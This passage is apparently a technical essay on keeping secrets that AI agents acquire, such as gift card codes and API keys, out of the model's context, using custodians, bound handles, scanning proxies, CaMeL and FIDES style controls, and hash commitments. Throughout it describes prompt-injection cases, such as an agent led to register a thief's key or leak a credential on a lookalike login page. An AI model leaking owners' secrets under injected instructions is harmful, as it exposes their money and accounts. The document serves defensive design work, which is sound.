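The plaintext files remain. In June, Stripe told users to create a separate project for each environment, such as development or production, but a single project can now have several environments, each with its own plaintext file. Deleting a file helps only until the next new service, upgrade or key rotation in that environment, after which the tool writes it again.

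An owner who wants more protection can run the tool under a separate user account or in a container that the agent can't enter. The agent can still write code that refers to `DATABASE_URL` by name, and a custodian can run the code where the value is available. But code that can use the value can usually print it too, so the custodian also has to check what the program returns.

### Scanning for text that looks like a secret

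Few owners can get a field list written for every service an agent might use. A proxy can instead search all incoming responses for text that looks like a secret. The proxy has to decrypt encrypted web traffic to search it, so the owner has to trust the proxy with everything the agent reads.

PolicyLayer's *What is Secret Scanning (Tool Output)?* describes a product that searches tool responses for secrets in common formats, such as Amazon and GitHub keys, database connection strings and private key blocks. It redacts or blocks any response that matches. The filter in Kindo's *MCP API data loss prevention* also blocks responses it can't inspect, and the call fails if the filter breaks down. Kindo tells developers not to retry a blocked call, because the same policy would block it again.

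Blocking the response is a sensible default when the agent is only looking something up. If the agent is making a purchase, though, blocking leaves it with only an error message after the owner has paid. The proxy therefore has to store the blocked response and tell the agent that the order may have gone through, so that it doesn't buy a second card.

Scanning, like filtering secrets from logs, works better for API keys than for gift card codes, but it can miss keys too. A scanner that checked only for the formats of particular services would have missed about 45 percent of the strings GitGuardian flagged in 2025, a count that includes false alarms.

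The gift card code in the example has no prefix. A pattern that matches any sixteen capital letters and digits would find it in `code` and `instructions`, but not in `barcode_data`, where it is 24 characters long and partly lowercase.

False alarms can outnumber real finds because few responses contain a code. Suppose an agent receives 10,000 responses and 20 of them contain a code. A scanner that catches 95 percent of codes and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other responses would catch 19 codes, miss one and raise about 100 false alarms. These numbers are made up, but the imbalance is typical of searches for something rare. Some false alarms would hide an order number the agent needs for its next step.

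A field list has few false alarms, and it catches a code in a listed field no matter what the code looks like. Its misses are more systematic, because if the developer misunderstood a field, every order of that type will expose its code until someone notices. But a mistake that happens every time is easy to find by testing. Link, for example, has a test mode that issues a known card number without charging anyone, so an operator can make a test purchase and then search the context, logs and traces for that number.

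The best arrangement is probably field lists for known services and a scanner for the rest. Once the custodian has captured a code, it can also search later responses for that exact value, as Varlock does with supplied keys.

According to Varlock, its search covers only uncompressed text responses of up to 2 MB. The agent's program can ask the server for compressed text, which Varlock won't search. The search also misses copies of a secret that a server has shortened or encoded differently. A custodian can decompress each response before searching it and look for common variants of the code, such as Base64 or groups of four separated by hyphens, but it can't anticipate every encoding.

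### Buying and revealing as separate steps

Some issuers make capture easier by leaving the code out of the response to a purchase. Fluz, for example, sells gift cards through an API. In the sample program in its *Purchase a Gift Card*, the `purchaseGiftCard` call returns the amount, some ID numbers and the card's status. A second call, `revealGiftCardByGiftCardId`, takes the card's ID and returns the code, PIN and web link.

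Fluz's *Application Scopes* lists separate permissions for the two calls, `PURCHASE_GIFTCARD` and `REVEAL_GIFTCARD`. In one example, Fluz requests an access token that can list offers and buy cards but can't reveal them. An owner could give the agent this kind of token and let only the custodian reveal codes. The agent would buy the card and pass its ID to the custodian, which would fetch the code and store it.

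In this arrangement the custodian doesn't need to filter the purchase response. The owner has to trust Fluz to enforce the permissions and the custodian to protect the code. A mistake in the harness might expose the card's ID, but a thief couldn't use the ID without permission to reveal the code.

The separation fails if the agent can get a token with more permissions, so the custodian must also keep the credentials that create tokens. Better still, the owner can register the agent's software as a separate application and never grant it the reveal permission. Fluz's sample program instead requests seven permissions in one token, including both purchase and reveal, and then prints the card's details to the console, as Bitrefill's sample does.

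The custodian still has to identify the format of what it stores. Fluz lists five delivery formats, including a link alone, a PIN with a link, and a code with a prefix. It advises developers to take the format from the card's record, because the merchant's offer may have changed since the purchase. If the details aren't ready, Fluz recommends trying again after 0.3 seconds and doubling the wait each time, up to three minutes. The custodian has to make these calls because an agent could make them only with permission to reveal the code.

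Stripe's *Integrate the Provisioning API into your platform* describes the same separation for API keys in a private preview, version `2026-11-18.preview`, for companies that set up outside services for their customers. The company's server creates a resource such as a database, waits until its status is `complete`, and then calls `reveal_access_configuration`, which needs its own permission if the server uses a restricted key. Stripe tells developers not to let a coding agent call the API directly and to keep even the names of the credentials out of model prompts. This is stricter than Stripe Projects, which gives the model the names. The Provisioning API process also writes no plaintext file to the agent's computer.

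### Delivering the code to the owner

A custodian that encrypts each code for its owner still holds the readable code before encrypting it. The shop that issues the code can prevent this by doing the encryption itself. The owner's phone generates a key pair, the owner registers the public key with the shop, and the shop returns the code only as ciphertext that the phone can decrypt.

The owner then has to trust only the phone and the shop, which already has the code. The shop also has to encrypt the code with the right public key. If the agent supplied a key with each order, a prompt injection could make it supply a thief's key, and the shop would encrypt the code for the thief. The owner can prevent this by registering the key once, through a login that the agent can't use.

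Encryption also has practical drawbacks. The custodian can't use the code on the agent's behalf, and an owner who loses the phone that holds the private key loses the card too, unless the key is backed up. The agent should carry a handle and leave the ciphertext with the custodian, because one miscopied character could make the ciphertext impossible to decrypt. The responses that Bitrefill and Fluz document contain readable codes, so the shop would have to make a change to support this design.

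A shop can also send the secret through a channel that the agent can't read. For virtual payment cards, Fluz's *API reference* describes a call that returns a short link. When the user opens the link on a phone, Fluz's app adds the card to Apple Pay or Google Pay, so the developer's software doesn't have to handle the card number. A developer who uses this call should check whether the link works for anyone who opens it, because such a link is a bearer secret too and the agent shouldn't see it.

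### MCP's URL mode

MCP's elicitation feature lets a server ask the user for information during a task. In form mode, the answer passes through the client, the software that connects the model to the server. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) forbids servers from asking for passwords, API keys or payment credentials in this mode. For those they must use URL mode, in which the server sends a web address and the client asks the user for permission to open it. The user then interacts with the server in a browser, and the client receives only the address.

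URL mode is mainly for input, such as an existing API key that the user pastes into a web page, but it also protects one type of acquired secret. If the page sends the user to log in to another service, that service can then issue an access token to the MCP server. The specification requires the server to store the token and never send it to the client. Agent Client Protocol, a separate standard for connecting agents to client software, has a similar rule that explicitly covers the model's context.

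The rule covers only credentials that a server obtains through URL mode. A gift card code arrives in the result of an ordinary purchase, so a server that buys a card and returns the code to the client doesn't break the rule.

A careful server could still use URL mode to deliver the card. It would tell the model that the order had arrived and ask the client to open a page where the owner could see the code. The specification doesn't allow links that contain credentials or that open a protected page without a login, so the owner would have to sign in. The client's `accept` message shows only that the owner agreed to open the page, not that they saw the code. The Model Context Protocol used to have a notification for completed interactions, but it no longer does. The client now repeats its original request to find out what happened.

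MCP results can also have a `_meta` field. Some chat applications let a tool display a small interface called a widget, and OpenAI describes `_meta` as hidden data available to the widget. The model reads a different field, `structuredContent`, word for word. In principle, a server could put the code in `_meta`, and the widget could show it to the owner.

Applications don't handle this field consistently. *MCP Apps*, a developer's bug report on the forum of the code editor Cursor, describes how Cursor removes `_meta` before the result reaches the widget, so the owner would see no code. A more worrying case is a user's trace in *Why can the model see the structured content*, a discussion on LangChain's forum, where the software put the whole tool result, including `_meta`, into the message for the model. The field was empty, but it could have held a code. An owner should rely on `_meta` only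 after testing the particular application.

### Keys that never leave custody

Some services accept a public key in place of a password or API key. The custodian generates a key pair and sends the service only the public key. When the agent needs access, the service sends a fresh challenge and the custodian signs it with the private key. SSH keys have worked this way for decades. The service never sends a private key, so there is nothing to remove from its responses, and the agent can safely read the public key.

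The owner has to trust the custodian to generate an unpredictable key and keep it safe, and trust the service to register the right public key. An agent under an attacker's influence might register the attacker's key, so the custodian should either send the public key to the service directly or check which key the service has on file. Some services offer to generate the key pair and provide the private key as a download. The custodian should decline, because accepting would put the private key in a response, like any other acquired secret.

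Many services return an access token in response to a signed request. That token is usually a bearer secret, so the custodian has to intercept it too. Gift cards can't use signatures as long as brands accept only a code.

### Other ways into the context

A custodian that handles the main response correctly can still leak the secret elsewhere, commonly through error messages. In Stripe's example of a revealed credential, the database address contains the username and password, and a program that fails to connect may print the whole address. The custodian should keep the original message in a protected log and give the agent one of a few fixed messages, such as "connection refused".

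Debug traces often record entire responses. Stripe Projects has a `--debug` option that logs requests to Stripe's API, and Stripe's guide for agents suggests using it after an unknown error. The owner should check what that log contains before letting an agent turn it on. The custodian should run as a separate process, outside the harness's tracing, and log only selected fields. Stripe's advice for the Provisioning API is a reasonable starting point: object and request IDs, status changes, the type of action, HTTP status and error codes.

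Retrying a purchase can expose a code or buy a second card. The client might retry because the connection dropped after the shop charged the owner but before the response arrived. Many services let the client attach an idempotency key, which marks repeated requests as the same purchase. Link returns its original response when it receives the same key again. If a shop does this and its original response contained a code, the repeated response will contain it too, so it also has to go through the custodian. The custodian should save the key before sending the request so that it can reuse the key after a crash. Fluz's sample program generates a new key inside its purchase function, so rerunning it would count as a new purchase.

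Stripe's Provisioning API doesn't yet support idempotency keys. Stripe tells developers to record each planned change before making the request. After a timeout, they should look up what the service created and get a user's approval before retrying.

Encoded and split values can get past a custodian that checks one field at a time. Fluz has a delivery format called `PIN_AS_CODE`, which suggests that the PIN serves as the code. A custodian that removed `code` but treated `pin` as harmless could then expose the whole card. Withholding the entire object, as in the gift card example, avoids this.

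An agent that shops through a browser may see the code on the confirmation page. The custodian can take over the browser before that page loads, save the code and return the agent to a page that doesn't show it. Covering the code in screenshots isn't enough if the agent can also read the page's text.

Finally, many shops send the code by email. An agent with access to the owner's inbox could come across it weeks later while searching for something else. The owner can give the shop an address that the agent can't read, or have the custodian take the code out of shops' messages before they reach the inbox. The shop's order history may also show the code, so it needs similar protection.

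## What the agent holds instead of the secret

After the custodian removes the gift card code from the shop's response, the agent has only the handle `sec_q81vn4`, which no one but the custodian can turn back into the code. How much a thief gains by copying a handle depends on what else the custodian checks before acting on it.

The simplest handle is a plain name, such as `DATABASE_URL` in Stripe Projects. Anyone can supply the name, so the custodian must use something else to decide whether to act on a request, such as the connection it came through. A bearer handle is a long random string that the custodian accepts from anyone. A bound handle is also random, but the custodian accepts it only in one session, for one purpose and at certain destinations.

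| Handle | What a thief gains by copying it from a log | What an attacker gains by controlling the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Plain name | Nothing, unless the thief can also pose as the agent | Everything the custodian lets that agent do |
| Bearer handle | Every use the handle permits, until it expires or the owner cancels it | The same uses |
| Bound handle | Nothing outside the agent's session | The permitted purpose at the permitted destinations |

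Losing a bearer handle is still better than losing the gift card code, because Amazon won't accept the handle and the owner can cancel it. But anyone who has the handle and can reach the custodian can use it, so it needs the same protection as other bearer secrets. It also has to be long enough that an attacker can't guess it over the network. The six random characters in `sec_q81vn4` give 36⁶ possibilities, or about 31 bits, which is enough for a bound handle but not for a bearer handle.

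*SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) uses bound handles to keep protected data away from an agent's software. Its gateway records who may use each handle, in which session, until when, for which version of the data and at which outside destinations.

The custodian also needs a reliable way to tell sessions apart. If the agent just included a session number in each request, a thief could copy the number along with the handle. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) solves this for a custodian that runs on the same machine as the agent. The two communicate through a Unix domain socket, a local connection that lets the operating system identify the process at the other end. Each request also carries a rising sequence number, a nonce and a timestamp, so a copied request won't work a second time. All this relies on the operating system, and *CapSeal* excludes attackers who have administrator access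 to the machine.

None of these handles stops an attacker who controls the agent through prompt injection, because the agent is then a confused deputy with a valid handle. The custodian can only limit the damage. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a healthcare architecture that puts a credential proxy next to each agent. An attacker who takes over the agent can send requests through the proxy but can't read the keys, and the proxy limits the number, destination and size of the agent's requests.

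A handle should also give the model enough information to plan. *SlotGuard* (2026) criticises tools that replace every secret with a label such as `API_KEY`, because the model then can't determine what kind of value it has or where it belongs. The custodian's response in the gift card example therefore includes `"kind": "gift_card_code"` next to the handle. The SlotGuard system sits between the agent's software and the model provider. It turns references back into real values on the user's machine before the agent acts on them, so it hides secrets from the model but not from the agent's own code.

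### Why the handle shouldn't come from the secret

Using a hash of the code as its handle can expose the code, although it saves generating a random handle and always gives the same code the same handle. The handle appears in the context, the logs and the traces, where many people can copy it. The weakest gift card code considered earlier has only 10¹² possibilities, so a computer that tests a billion hashes per second can try them all in about 17 minutes.

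An encrypted copy of the code would resist guessing, but everyone who kept a log would have the ciphertext, and a single leaked key would decrypt every copy. Cancelling the handle would not help, because the ciphertext would still contain the code.

Ma and Schmid's reference is "neither a hash of the secret nor an encrypted copy". They suggest computing it as

HMAC-SHA256(*k*, nonce ‖ session ‖ object)

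where HMAC-SHA256 is a hash function that also takes a secret key *k*, and ‖ means joining the values together. The object is the stored item that the handle refers to, and the nonce makes every handle different. The custodian finds the secret by looking up the handle in a table. If it deletes the row, the handle becomes a meaningless string. A random string from the operating system would work just as well, since the security comes from the table.

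### One request from start to finish

An API key makes a better first example than a gift card because the agent uses it repeatedly. Suppose the agent has opened an account with a cloud provider, and the custodian has captured the new key and returned the handle `sec_m40xt7`. To list its servers, the agent writes a request with the handle where the key would go (the address is invented):

```http
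GET /v1/servers HTTP/1.1
Host: api.cloud.example
Authorization: Bearer sec_m40xt7
```

The harness sends this to the custodian, which looks up the handle and checks that the request came from the right session and that the handle hasn't expired or reached its limit on uses. It then checks that the host, port, path and use of encryption match the permitted destination. The custodian decrypts the key only after all these checks pass, then puts it in the `Authorization` header. It connects to the provider, verifies the provider's certificate and sends the request. It removes any secrets from the reply and gives the rest to the agent. Its log records the handle, destination, time and result, but not the key.

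The custodian should replace the handle only in the header where the key belongs. If it replaced the handle everywhere, a prompt injection could make the agent write `sec_m40xt7` in a public comment on the provider's website, and the custodian would publish the real key. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) guards against this. It runs each agent job in a small virtual machine with no network card, so every connection must go through a proxy on the host computer. The proxy inserts a key into one header, only for destination hosts that match exactly, and blocks the key's placeholder anywhere else in the traffic it can read. In one test, Ghosh put the placeholder in another header, and the proxy blocked it.

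Some services expect the key in another place. Infisical's *How Agent Vault Works* describes a broker that can also insert secrets into a request's path or body. The custodian needs this flexibility, but the owner should still name one exact field for each service.

These checks have to happen outside both the service and the model. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that a service can't distinguish the intended agent from a compromised one when both send the same static API key. Models are also poor at checking destinations. *CredLeakBench* (2026) measured how often agents entered credentials on suspicious login pages. GPT-5-mini did so in 71.9 percent of cases when the user directed it to sign in, and in 22.4 percent when the instructions included the official domain and told the model to compare against it. Claude Opus 4.8 leaked credentials in 9.4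 percent of cases with a lookalike domain, but in 90.6 percent of cases where the domain was right and the connection was unencrypted. A few lines of ordinary code would catch all of those unencrypted connections. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) applies the same principle to logins by having trusted software choose the destination instead of the agent.

A custodian can also give the secret to a program for as long as the program runs. According to Biometric Update's *1Password, Keycard present tools for secure AI agent credential delegation*, 1Password does this for OpenAI's coding agent Codex. After the user approves, 1Password supplies the secret to an authorised process without writing it to disk. This suits programs that expect an environment variable, but a program the agent wrote could print the secret. If the custodian inserts the secret into the outgoing request instead, the agent's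 code never has it.

### Redeeming the card without revealing it

A gift card code usually goes into a form on the brand's website, and redeeming it can't be undone. The published designs cover API keys and SSH keys, but most of their steps also apply to gift card codes.

The owner first allows the handle to be used once, to add the card's balance to the owner's Amazon account. The agent then asks the custodian to redeem `sec_q81vn4`. The request doesn't include an account that an injected instruction could change. The custodian opens Amazon's redemption page in a browser that the agent can't see, checks that the page belongs to the owner's account and enters the code. It tells the agent only that the owner's balance has gone up by 25 dollars.

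Checking only the website would not be enough, because a thief's Amazon account is on the same website as the owner's. For a gift card, the destination has to include the account.

Before submitting the form, the custodian should record that it is about to redeem the card. If the connection drops afterwards, nobody knows whether the redemption went through. A second attempt might produce a message that someone has already used the code, which looks exactly like theft. The custodian can avoid this confusion by checking the account's balance before trying again.

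A drawback of this arrangement is that the custodian needs access to the owner's Amazon account, which is probably worth far more than 25 dollars. An owner who redeems a card twice a year would do better to enter the code personally.

Sometimes the agent has to choose the account, for example when the card is a present for a colleague. The owner can then approve the request, but the approval must cover exactly what the custodian will do. In Ma and Schmid's system, the gateway writes the action, caller, session, inputs and context in a fixed format and computes a keyed hash of the result. An approval applies only to that hash. Before acting, the executor, a separate component, computes the hash again and checks that the approval is recent and unused. It exchanges handles for real values only after these checks pass. If the agent changes the recipient after the approval, the hash changes and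 the executor rejects the request. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) likewise ties each confirmation to a hash of the complete tool call.

Approval also depends on the owner reading the request. The approval screen should show the colleague's name or email address, since few people will notice a wrong account number. It should appear rarely, because people who have to approve everything soon stop reading.

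### Showing the code to the owner

In the test case, after a month, the owner asks in the chat for the code itself, and the agent sends the custodian a release request with the handle. The custodian ignores any delivery address in the request and sends a notification to the phone the owner registered in advance. The owner unlocks the phone, signs in to the custodian's app and reads the code. The agent learns only that the release took place.

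The owner should also be able to open the app without asking the agent. Otherwise, a deleted conversation or a cancelled subscription could cut off the owner's access to the card.

A chat application could display the code next to the conversation instead. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) describes a very similar design. The model sees only a variable name, which it includes in its message, and an ordinary program called the Controller fills in the content and displays the message to the user. A developer who does this has to keep the displayed version out of the conversation history, since many chat applications send the whole history back to the model with the next message.

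The owner can still reveal the code to the agent by pasting it into the chat, perhaps to ask why Amazon rejected it. Willison also warns that an assistant could talk a user into copying hidden data to an attacker's website. A custodian can put a warning next to the code, but it can't control what the owner does with the code.

### Variables that a planner never reads

A custodian can keep a secret from the model with the same mechanism that Willison designed to protect the model from dangerous text. His pattern uses two language models. The privileged model can use tools but reads only trusted input, such as the user's request. The quarantined model reads emails and web pages but has no tools. If the user wants a summary of the latest email, the privileged model tells the Controller to fetch the email and store it as `$VAR1`. The quarantined model summarises `$VAR1`, and the Controller stores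 the summary as `$VAR2` and displays it. The privileged model never reads the email or the summary, so it can't act on an instruction hidden in the email.

Such a system could pass a gift card code around as `$VAR1`. But the quarantined model shouldn't read the code itself, because the code would then be in that model's context, and the model's provider may log it.

Willison himself called the solution "pretty bad" because it adds complexity and makes assistants less pleasant to use. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains a more specific flaw that Google DeepMind later found. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model has to find the address, and hidden text in the notes could make it return an attacker's address instead. The privileged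 model would then send the document to the attacker, even though it never reads the hidden text.

CaMeL, DeepMind's system, deals with this by tracking where each value came from. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted version of Python. A special interpreter runs the program and records which values depend on which others. In this example, the interpreter can trace the address to the notes. If the address isn't on a list the user trusts, the interpreter can stop and ask.

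If an email tells the agent which account should receive the gift card, a handle keeps the code hidden but doesn't show that the account name came from a stranger. CaMeL's interpreter would have that information, but someone has to write the rules and keep them up to date, a burden DeepMind acknowledges.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a related system from Microsoft. FIDES attaches labels to data, including a list of people who may read it. If Alice and Bob may read one document and Bob and Carol may read another, only Bob may read a text based on both. Before the agent sends anything, FIDES checks that every recipient is on the list. So a gift card code labelled for the owner alone could not go into an email to anyone else, even if the planner tried to send it.

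Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of agent tasks with planted prompt injections. With suitable rules, FIDES stopped every attack. Its guarantee covers data the agent sends directly, but an observer might still learn something from the choice and order of the agent's tool calls.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues explain in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) that a CaMeL plan can't depend on what the tools return, while a FIDES planner may choose to open a variable and read it. FIDES then restricts what the agent can do next. That compromise is sensible for a to-do list but bad for a gift card code, because restricting later actions doesn't remove the code from the context or the traces.

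FIDES also has a less obvious gap, because it puts a result in a variable only if the result's label is stricter than the label of the conversation so far. Once the planner has opened one document that only the owner may read, a gift card code with the same label would go straight into the context. Prudentia, the agent that Kolluri and colleagues built on top of FIDES, opens all of its variables if it opens one without asking the user to vouch for the contents. This makes sense for their purpose, because a planner that has read one piece of untrusted text gains little from avoiding the rest, but it would also put any secret in those variables into the context.

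A developer can close both gaps by storing the custodian's handle, rather than the code, in the variable. A planner that opens the variable then reads the handle, `sec_q81vn4`. This also keeps the code out of the agent program's memory, where FIDES stores its variables.

Systems of this type can make agents less useful. Kolluri and colleagues cite losses of up to 30 percent in completed tasks on AgentDojo. Much of the difficulty comes from tasks where the agent must read something before it knows what to do. Buying a card and delivering it takes the same steps whatever the code is, so hiding the code should barely reduce the agent's usefulness.

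*Turn* (Kizito, 2026) builds the idea into a programming language for agents. When a Turn program requests access to Stripe, it receives a value of type `Identity` that contains only the word "stripe". The language doesn't let the program convert this value to text, save it as JSON or pass it to a tool that prints. When the program makes a web request with the value, the software that runs Turn reads the real token from an environment variable and adds the `Authorization` header.

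A handle in Turn contains no secret, so a careless line of code can't expose one by printing the handle, as it could in other languages. Kizito's four tests of this all passed, but they are small checks by the language's author. One confirms that the value displays as `<identity stripe>`, and another that the program's memory holds only the provider's name. Kizito doesn't mention a check on the destination when describing the request step. Without one, a program could send the Stripe token to any website.

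Turn's tokens also have to be in the environment before the program requests them. An API key that the agent acquires while running would presumably arrive as ordinary text in a web response, which the `Identity` type would not protect, so a custodian would have to capture it first.

### What the tests found

On 27 September 2026, Kenney and colleagues ran two experiments on their company's vault. In each, they gave a sandboxed program access to one service and tried to find the service's key. They searched 20 environment variables and 12 places where credentials are often stored. They also sent requests to echo sites, which return whatever they receive, and to services that should not have received the key.

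The first experiment used FRED, an economic data service, and the second used GitHub. All 16 security checks passed. GitHub accepted an authenticated request although the program had supplied no key. None of the three echo sites returned a key, and OpenAI's API rejected a request for lacking credentials.

The request to FRED failed because the vault's settings put the key in the `Authorization` header, but FRED requires it in the web address. Kenney and colleagues scored working connections separately from security, so this failure isn't among the 16 checks. They present it as a reminder that a safely stored key may still not work.

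It also weakens the first experiment more than they say. An echo site that returns no key is good evidence only if the vault was inserting the key into permitted requests at the time. In the GitHub experiment, the successful authenticated request shows that it was. The FRED experiment doesn't show this, so its echo sites might have returned no key because the vault wasn't inserting one anywhere. The stronger evidence therefore comes from the GitHub experiment's two echo sites and one unrelated API.

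Kenney and colleagues acknowledge that their study is small. They chose the checks themselves, so a perfect score doesn't establish a failure rate. They didn't test redirects or a permitted service that an attacker has taken over.

A fault in a custodian can do more harm than a failed request. In *Never Give an AI Agent a Credential*, Bhinder (2026) warns that a bug in a broker can leak the key, insert the wrong one or let requests through unchecked. During work at TRM Labs to add support for another secret store to Infisical's broker, reviewers found that the new code accepted a token at startup without testing it, so a bad token would have failed silently later.

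Jin and colleagues compared CapSeal with two baseline systems that gave the agent its credentials directly. When a prompt asked for the API key, both baselines revealed it every time. CapSeal never did, which is unsurprising because its agent had no key to reveal. The researchers used fixed prompts and scripted programs, so the baseline rate doesn't show how often a current model would give up a key under a realistic attack. In the same test with SSH keys, none of the systems leaked anything, so that comparison can't show a benefit from CapSeal.

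The test of misuse has the same weakness. Jin and colleagues tried to make each system use its credentials at a forbidden address or for a forbidden command. No attempt succeeded against CapSeal or either baseline, and the confidence intervals imply about 100 trials per system. If the attempts also fail against a system without protection, the test can't show whether CapSeal's restrictions prevent misuse.

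CapSeal adds little delay. A direct web request took a median of 0.160 milliseconds, and CapSeal added 0.149. That nearly doubled the time, but only because the server was on the same machine. A request over the internet usually takes tens of milliseconds or more, so the added delay would be unnoticeable.

Ma and Schmid's results say more about misuse, because their unprotected agent often failed. They ran several defences with the same small model, GPT-4o mini:

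| System | Successful attacks, AgentDojo | Runs with a leak, AgentLeak | Successful attacks, Agent Security Bench | Ordinary tasks completed, AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 31.48% | 93.95% | 91.65% | 70.10% |
| Faramesh | 22.89% | 93.95% | 0% | 60.82% |
| SecureClaw | 0.64% | 3.23% | 0% | 60.82% |

Faramesh, another group's defence, stopped every attack on Agent Security Bench but didn't reduce leaks, which supports the view that controlling an agent's actions and hiding data from it are separate jobs. SecureClaw did both, but it lowered success on ordinary tasks by about nine percentage points. These are the developers' own measurements, and the model they tested is much weaker than current ones, so the baseline rates are probably higher than a modern agent's would be.

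### When a permitted request goes wrong

Kenney and colleagues' echo sites received no key because the owner hadn't permitted them as destinations. A permitted site that echoes requests is more dangerous, as Infisical's own demonstration shows. Its broker had permission to insert a credential into requests to the echo site Postman Echo. Claude Code sent a placeholder, the broker replaced it, and the site returned the real credential. Infisical presents this as proof that the replacement works and adds that only the placeholder was ever in Claude. But the reply goes back to the command that Claude ran, so the model can read the credential unless something removes it on the way.

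Ordinary services can return a key just as an echo site does, because some of their debugging pages and error messages repeat parts of a request. The custodian should permit only the paths the agent needs and search each reply for the key it has just inserted, as Tracekit Box does. A service could still return the key in an altered form, or save it in a log that the agent can open later. If a service accepts signed requests, the owner can avoid the problem by using them, because the private key never leaves the custodian.

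Redirects can leak the key if the custodian follows them automatically. A permitted site can answer a request by sending the caller to another address, and some software repeats the original headers there, including the key. The custodian should either treat the redirect as a new request and run every check again, or pass it back to the agent. If the agent follows it, the new request contains only the handle, and the custodian won't insert the key for a forbidden destination. Before passing the redirect back, the custodian should remove any key from it, because a service that takes its key in the web address may repeat the key in the new address.

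These checks still assume that the right name leads to the right computer. For web requests, the custodian can rely on the site's certificate to confirm this. For SSH, CapSeal compares the server's public key with one recorded in advance. Neither check can detect that an attacker has taken over the real server. The attacker doesn't get an SSH private key, because the server never receives it, but an API key reaches the server with every normal request, so the owner has to replace it.

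Setting destinations too broadly is probably the most common mistake, because broad settings cause fewer failed requests. A key that works anywhere on GitHub lets the agent update the owner's project, but it also lets a prompt injection copy private files to an attacker's project, since both requests go to the permitted host. Some permitted sites also fetch other addresses for the caller. Ghosh gives the example of a download service for the Go programming language, which could pass data on to a third party.

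CapSeal lets the owner specify the method, host, path and structure of a request. *The Claws in Plain Sight* describes a monitor that also checks which customer's account on a shared service will receive the data, and whether each value may appear in a particular field. Such rules could restrict an agent to posting only to the owner's project. But a harmful message can have the same structure as a useful one, and Ghosh says Tracekit Box doesn't evaluate what the agent sends to a permitted host. The owner still has to approve the content of requests that could do serious damage.

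When an agent passes work to another agent, it may include a handle in the instructions. If that is a bearer handle, the second agent can do everything with it that the first could. A handle bound to the first agent's session won't work for the second, which is safer but may interrupt a legitimate task. The first agent should instead ask the custodian for a new handle, bound to the second agent's session and limited to that agent's part of the work. For example, an agent that only has to report a card's status doesn't need permission to redeem the card. Keycard, a company that manages agents' identities, does something similar with access tokens. According to Biometric Update, it narrows access at each hand-over using OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, a standard way to trade one token for another with fewer permissions.

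The custodian can't stop the first agent from forwarding the second agent's requests under its own handle, because they arrive as valid requests from a valid session. The requests are still limited to the permitted purposes and destinations, and the log shows which session to shut down.

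## What a hash in a receipt fixes and what it gives away

The receipt needs a value computed from the code itself, so that a month later the owner can check that the custodian has returned the right sixteen characters. The handle `sec_q81vn4` is random, so it can't be used for this check. The agent and many people may see the receipt, so the value must not let them work out the code.

Cryptographers call such a value a commitment. The custodian computes it when the code arrives and puts it in the receipt. Later the custodian reveals the code and any random value used in the computation, which together are called the opening. Anyone who has the opening can repeat the computation and compare the result with the commitment in the receipt.

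A commitment is binding if the custodian can't find two different secrets that both match it. This prevents the custodian from swapping the gift card code for one it has already spent. A commitment is hiding if it gives someone without the opening no useful help in finding the secret. In the standard test for hiding, a guesser names two possible codes, the custodian commits to one at random, and the guesser has to say which one. If the commitment hides the code, the guesser does no better than chance.

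### A plain digest

The simplest candidate is a digest, the output of a hash function, such as the SHA-256 hash of the code. A digest is binding because the custodian would need two codes with the same digest to cheat, and a general search for any matching pair among 256-bit outputs takes about 2¹²⁸ hashes.

This holds only if the receipt contains the whole digest. *A2A-ForensicTrace* (2026), a format for evidence about what agents did, labels the relationships between its records with the first 24 hexadecimal characters (96 bits) of a hash. Short labels are fine there because a signed full-length hash covers the whole bundle. A 96-bit commitment would be much weaker, because finding two inputs with the same hash takes only about 2⁴⁸ tries.

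A plain digest fails the test for hiding because the guesser can hash both named codes and see which digest matches. A real thief has to try every possible code, as with a handle made by hashing the code, but current hardware can test far more than a billion codes per second.

Specops' *Do AI GPUs Make Password Cracking Faster?*, last updated in March 2026, gives benchmark results from the password recovery program Hashcat. (Specops sells password security software.) Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card for gaming, computes 27.7 billion SHA-256 hashes per second. The company's H200, a far more expensive chip for AI work, manages 15.1 billion. At the speed of the gaming card, an exhaustive search takes this long:

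| Secret | Possibilities | Entropy | Time to try all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 characters from 32 symbols, ten already known | 32⁶ | 30 bits | 0.04 seconds |
| 10 random digits | 10¹⁰ | 33 bits | 0.4 seconds |
| 16 digits, the first four the same on every card | 10¹² | 40 bits | 36 seconds |
| 16 random digits | 10¹⁶ | 53 bits | 4 days |
| 16 random characters from 32 symbols | 32¹⁶ | 80 bits | 1.4 million years |
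| Random 128-bit key | 2¹²⁸ | 128 bits | 4 × 10²⁰ years |

On average, the thief finds the code after trying half the possibilities. Shops often leave out the letters I and O and the digits 0 and 1 because they are easy to confuse, which leaves 32 symbols. The first and fifth rows could describe the same card. If the first six characters are the same for every card of that brand and value, and a confirmation page shows the last four, only six characters are left to guess.

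The 80-bit code is safe from one thief with one digest and one graphics card. But a thief with a million such digests can compare each guess with all of them at once, and can expect to find a first code in about 1.4 years. For a random 128-bit API key, even that advantage makes no practical difference, so a plain digest of the key hides it well enough. (A custodian that treats API keys and gift cards differently has to know which is which, though, and it gains very little by using the weaker method for either.)

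The thief doesn't need to contact Amazon during the search. A redemption page can slow down or block a visitor who enters thousands of wrong codes, but nobody can do the same to a program comparing hashes on the thief's own computer. When it finds a match, the thief redeems the card on the first attempt.

### The agent as a guesser

The agent is one of the possible thieves. It may well read the receipt, since the owner might ask it to file the receipt or list recent purchases, and most harnesses let it run programs. Even without a graphics card, an agent testing only 10 million hashes per second on an ordinary processor could try every 10-digit code in 17 minutes, and the six unknown characters in the first row in less than two minutes. The custodian would have removed the code from the shop's response, then put into the agent's context a hash from which a short program can recover it.

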